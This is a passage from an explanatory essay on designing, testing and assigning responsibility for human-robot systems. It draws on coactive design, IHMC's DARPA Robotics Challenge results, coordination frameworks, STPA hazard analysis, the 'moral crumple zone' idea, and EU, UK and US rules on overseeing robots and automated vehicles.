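Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who helped to develop coactive design, think designers should find out what a person depends on the robot for and support that dependence, rather than aim to promote trust. A nurse who sends a blood sample by robot depends on it to reach the laboratory in time, keep its drawer shut and alert her if it gets stuck. She may be right to rely on it for the first two but not for the third, so no single level of trust in the robot would be accurate for all three.

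This approach also changes what designers build. The nurse depends on a timely delivery, so they could give her an expected arrival time, updated as the robot travels, and a way to call it back while the sample is still usable. She also depends on being told about problems, so they could have the robot report every few minutes, which would let her notice if the reports stopped. Whatever she feels about the robot, these features help her see when she should stop relying on it and give her a way to respond.

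A nurse still needs enough general trust to try the robot, or she will never find out what it can do. A hospital could suggest that she start by sending toiletries, and show her the robot's record with blood samples before she sends one. The table-clearing robot also started with low-risk objects, but here the nurse would know why, and she would not have to infer from toiletry deliveries that her samples were safe.

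## How can a human-robot system be designed, tested and held to account as a whole?

Designers often split a job into tasks and give each one to either the person or the robot. Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design because dividing the work this way overlooks how the two can help each other. For example, a supervisor might point out a door handle that the robot has missed, but only if the system lets her see the robot's camera view and mark the handle on it.

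### Designing for interdependence

Some help is essential, as when a robot without an arm needs someone to open a door. Other help is optional but improves the work, as when one porter warns another that the floor is wet. Johnson and colleagues call these *hard* and *soft* interdependence, and suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft interdependence. Help can also create new needs. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to avoid obstacles also needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

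Their method works roughly like this:

1. Break the job into steps and list the knowledge, skills and resources that each one requires.
2. Judge whether each party could do the step reliably, unreliably, only in part or not at all.
3. Judge whether the others could supply something essential, make the step more reliable, make it more efficient or do nothing useful.
4. Choose which of these combinations to support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
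5. Build the features that this requires, and check how each one affects the rest of the work.

"Direct" includes advising and warning as well as giving orders. The table applies the method to a hypothetical one-armed hospital robot opening a ward door while a supervisor in another building watches through its camera.

| Step | Robot | Supervisor's help | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
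| Find the handle | Unreliable | Makes it more reliable | She sees where the robot thinks the handle is | She knows it will ask if unsure | She can move the marker |
| Check that nobody is behind the door | Cannot do it | None, as she sees only what the camera sees | Both need information from the other side | People on the ward know the door is about to open | People on the ward can stop the robot |
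| Turn the handle | Unreliable | Makes it more reliable | She sees the robot's hand and the handle | She sees the planned movement before it starts | She can change, repeat or cancel it |
| Push the door and drive through | Reliable | None, as the connection is too slow for her to adjust the push | She sees whether the doorway is clear afterwards | She knows the robot will stop if the door resists | She can tell it to stop |

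Better software for the robot or more training for the supervisor wouldn't solve the problem in the second row, because neither the robot nor the supervisor can see through the door. The hospital has to involve someone or something else. It could fit a sensor on the other side, or have the robot announce itself and open the door slowly.

The robot must also be able to detect whether the supervisor is connected, and whether her answer is about the current door or the previous one.

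### What the DARPA Robotics Challenge shows

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, to develop robots for disaster response. They competed for the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). In the virtual round in 2013, 26 teams from eight countries remotely operated the same simulated humanoid, Atlas, which had to cross rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. IHMC won with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39.

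The method changed how the team automated the hose task. The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. These attempts often failed because the robot couldn't check its own grip and automatic playback gave the operator no chance to check it either. The team then let the operator step through the recording and preview each movement, but any failure meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a movement. During the contest, 8 of the 50 recordings the team played failed, and the operator recovered from all eight failures.

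Keeping several ways to do the same thing also proved useful. Operators gave 99 per cent of their arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1 per cent controlled individual joints, and without them the team would have failed three of its five hose runs.

The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) came second in both later rounds, which used real robots. Its *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes its two attempts at the 2015 finals. On the first day, the robot fell twice, once because the operator didn't realise that a step down required special settings and once partly because of a software bug. On the second day, it completed all eight tasks in just over 50 minutes. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*, only three of the 23 finalists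 completed every task.

The virtual round is better evidence for coactive design than the finals because every team had the same robot. But the teams differed in their engineers, walking software and amount of practice, and nobody compared IHMC's team with a similar one that didn't use the method. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it.

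Robot design probably also affected the results of the finals. The winning team, KAIST, had a robot with both legs and wheels, which worked very well on flat floors. According to The Robot Report, the third-placed team divided work between person and robot in much the same way as IHMC. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) compared the teams in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* and found that balancing the operator's capabilities with the robot's was among the features that went with better performance. Both findings support the general idea of teamwork more than IHMC's particular method.

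The contest's scoring also hid how much the robots depended on human rescue. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, point out that people had to rescue many of the robots, which might be impossible after a nuclear accident. They judged that, of the teams that attempted every task, only two would have got through both days without such help, and IHMC was not one of them. One of the two was the researchers' own team, but rescues were clearly needed, since IHMC's own account mentions a reset after its first fall.

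### Coordination as work that changes over time

An interdependence table shows who needs what from whom, but not how often. If a supervisor has to check a robot's plan every ten seconds, she can do little else. IJtsma and Hargis designed their framework (revised in November 2026) to reveal such demands.

Its network of functions and resources has four layers. Two describe the task, with resources such as a map and functions such as planning a path. The other two describe coordination. Their resources are the knowledge people and robots need about each other, such as the supervisor's awareness of the robot's battery level, and their functions keep that knowledge up to date.

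IJtsma and Hargis applied this to a ground vehicle crossing debris at a nuclear plant with help from a remote operator. Either the vehicle or the operator could perform each of three functions: locating the vehicle, locating obstacles and planning the path. They scored each division of work on *modularity*, a measure of how well it kept closely linked functions together. A higher score means fewer links between the two roles, and so probably less need to coordinate.

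The best available score was 0.082, when the operator located both the vehicle and the obstacles, or did all three jobs. The worst was −0.163, when the operator only planned the path. Planning alone would require the operator and the robot to constantly exchange information and plans, although a designer might have expected it to be the lightest job for a person.

The researchers then simulated 135 runs, varying how far ahead the vehicle could sense and plan and how old its plan could become before someone had to update it. In simple terms:

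Longest safe time between plans ≈ distance checked ahead ÷ speed

A vehicle that has checked 10 metres ahead and moves at half a metre per second reaches the end of its checked path after 20 seconds. If dust cuts its view to 5 metres, it needs a new plan every 10 seconds, which doubles the operator's coordination work. In the simulations, the vehicle drove into debris when its plan was too old, while updating the plan more often than necessary added work for little benefit.

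The framework is a design aid, and IJtsma and Hargis state that it is not for verification or validation. Their simulated people and robots act instantly and never make mistakes. A way of working that is difficult under these conditions will almost certainly be difficult in reality, but one that looks easy in the simulation might still fail in practice. IJtsma and Hargis have demonstrated the framework on only one case, with one person and one robot, and haven't yet tested whether designers who use it make better decisions.

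### Testing the whole system

A hospital has to test the system with the staff who will run it. At the DARPA finals, one person operated IHMC's robot, a co-pilot kept a checklist of past mistakes, and two others planned the run. The team found that a co-pilot could prevent many failures. If a hospital saw such a demonstration and then put one technician in charge of ten robots, it would be using a different system from the one it saw.

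*Rare failures.* If a robot opens a door 300 times without hitting anyone, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. Statisticians use a simple rule for this. After a number of independent trials with no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that:

Failure rate < 3 ÷ number of trials

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials. It is more practical to cause failures on purpose, for example by putting a padded dummy behind the door or covering part of the camera.

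The supervisor should not know when these failures will happen. Airport security services similarly test their staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a supervisor catches 18 of 20 planted failures, her true detection rate could be from about 68 to 99 per cent, so a hospital would need many more trials to measure it well. Planting failures more often than they really occur would provide those trials sooner, but would probably make her more alert than usual and so inflate her measured detection rate.

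IHMC sometimes asked untrained people to operate its robot because they were likely to try things experienced operators wouldn't. A hospital's tests should also include visitors who have never seen the robot. Some will hold the door open, and the robot may then reach for a handle that has moved.

*Unfamiliar details.* Testing in a replica of the workplace isn't enough. Atkeson and colleagues report that three leading teams had bugs that extensive practice on copies of the DARPA course had not revealed, and that KAIST had trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The hospital should therefore test the robot on its own doors, including the stiff ones.

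Testers should cut communications with the robot at every step of the task, including while it is in a doorway, where stopping could keep a fire door open. Many demonstrations omit this test. For example, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition achieved its later laboratory results with good lighting and an uninterrupted connection.

A hospital's fire doors may all close at once when a fire alarm sounds, which could lead many robots to request help from one supervisor at the same time. A fire drill would show whether the robots can get out of people's way without a response from the supervisor.

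Testers should record whether the robot opened the door, how much time porters and nurses spent helping it, and how much it delayed other people. They should also repeat some tests with a second supervisor or a better network connection. If the results improve a lot, spending money on staff or the network may help the hospital more than buying a better robot.

### Finding hazards that no broken part explains

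Testers also need a way to decide which failures to cause. In a traditional hazard analysis, analysts go through the robot's parts and work out what would happen if each one failed. For example, the robot may push the door too hard if its force sensor reads too low, or let go of the handle if its gripper's motor fails. This analysis is necessary, but someone can get hurt even when every part works as designed.

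*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts instead with a list of the losses analysts want to prevent, such as injury to a patient. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the work and what information comes back to each controller. Then they ask how each command could be unsafe and what could cause that. The table shows this analysis for the command to open the door.

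| How the command could be unsafe | Example | How it could happen with every part working |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The robot blocks the door during an evacuation | The supervisor is helping another robot |
| Someone gives it when the door should stay shut | The door hits a patient | Neither the robot nor the supervisor can see behind it |
| It comes too early or too late | The robot moves as a child steps in front of it | The supervisor approved it while looking at an old image |
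| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The robot releases the door onto a passing bed | The robot was programmed to let go once it was through |

An analysis of the robot's parts could easily miss all four. The remedies also go beyond the robot and include limiting how many robots a supervisor oversees, showing her the age of each image and making her approval expire after a few seconds.

At a rehearsal for the DARPA finals, Atkeson and colleagues' robot was stepping sideways through a door when the guard around its head caught on the frame. Nothing had broken, but another step could have pulled the robot over. Its software detected an unexpected sideways force and kept both feet on the ground. The researchers found that simply stopping in such cases gave the remote operator enough time to help.

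STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so a hospital still has to decide which ones deserve money and attention. The results also depend on who takes part, because analysts who have never worked on a ward might not think of the passing bed. A hospital also still needs the analysis of parts to estimate how often the gripper's motor will fail.

### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the supervisor clicks "proceed" and the door injures a patient. The records will contain her approval but may not indicate that she had no way of seeing the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame for an accident they had little real control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

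In a 2019 paper, Elish discussed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. But she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame even if others escaped their share.

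Elish's argument is compatible with holding someone responsible when an operator lacks control. That responsibility has to rest with people or organisations, because a robot can't compensate a patient or learn a moral lesson from punishment. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that meaningful human control requires at least one person, among those who design or use a system, to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. Under this condition, someone else must take on that role if the supervisor can't.

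In the case of the door, an investigator could ask whether the supervisor could have known about the patient and whether she had the authority and time to stop the robot. If a nurse had warned her and she clicked "proceed" anyway, she would bear much of the blame. If she could not see behind the door, the hospital and the manufacturer would have to explain why they asked for her approval at all.

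Designers can use IJtsma and Hargis's distinction between ability, authority and responsibility to look for moral crumple zones before an accident. Anyone who is responsible for a function without the ability or authority to control it is likely to take the blame for other people's decisions. The remedy is to give that person more control or make someone else responsible.

### What the law assesses

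Laws on robots and automated vehicles divide responsibility in different ways, and most of them regulate parts of the human-robot system separately.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override it and stop it safely. The article mentions automation bias, but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. This is a weak protection, because a supervisor who knows about automation bias may still be unable to concentrate on an uneventful screen for hours. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

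EU amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Not every robot counts as high-risk. During the negotiations, lawmakers reconsidered how the Act should apply to machinery, so robot makers need to check the amended text.

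The EU Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and mainly concerns manufacturers, who must assess a machine's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Where an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisor, the manufacturer must provide a way to inform her remotely and alert her to dangerous situations. She must also be able to stop the machine or move it to a safe position. These requirements resemble the "observe" and "direct" columns of an interdependence table. But the Regulation doesn't limit how many machines she may supervise. Staffing is mainly the employer's responsibility under general workplace safety law.

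The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to making whoever is in control responsible. It covers vehicles on roads and other public places, so it wouldn't normally apply to a robot inside a hospital. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. A person in the vehicle who could take over, the "user-in-charge", generally can't be prosecuted for the way it drives itself, but becomes responsible again once the vehicle has signalled her to take over and she has had enough time to do so. On journeys without such a person, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems. The government has been aiming to put the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027.

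In the United States, NHTSA can require recalls of defective vehicles and makes companies report certain crashes. Federal safety standards don't specifically cover remote staff, which is why Senator Markey called in 2026 for federal oversight of these workers. States have their own rules. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies with driverless cars to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and to let firefighters and police beside a car speak to a remote human operator. These rules address some of the problems that Waymo's power-cut response exposed, but the telephone line won't help much unless someone answers it quickly.

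| Law | Duties for the product's maker | Position of the person supervising or using it | Duties for the organisation running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Make effective oversight possible | Must have competence, training and authority, which the organisation has to ensure | Assign and support overseers, and monitor the system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Assess risks and provide controls for a supervisor | Receives information and alerts | Mostly left to workplace-safety law |
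| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Meet the self-driving standard and answer for how the vehicle drives | Must take over after a proper request | Detect and deal with problems when nobody in the vehicle is in charge |
| US federal and California rules | Correct defects and report certain crashes | Federal safety standards set no specific duties for remote staff | In California, stay reachable by emergency services |

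None of these laws goes as far as Murphy and Woods's first law, which would forbid deploying a robot unless the whole human-robot system met the highest standards. A manufacturer could provide a good stop button and a hospital could train its supervisor properly, yet she might still be supervising too many robots to press the button in time.

A hospital could deal with part of this gap in its contract by requiring the manufacturer to state how many robots one supervisor can handle, how quickly she must respond and what the robot will do if she doesn't. The hospital would then be responsible for providing that staffing, and the manufacturer for how the robot behaves when the staffing is in place. If the hospital later wanted to give the supervisor twice as many robots, both would know they had to test the system again.
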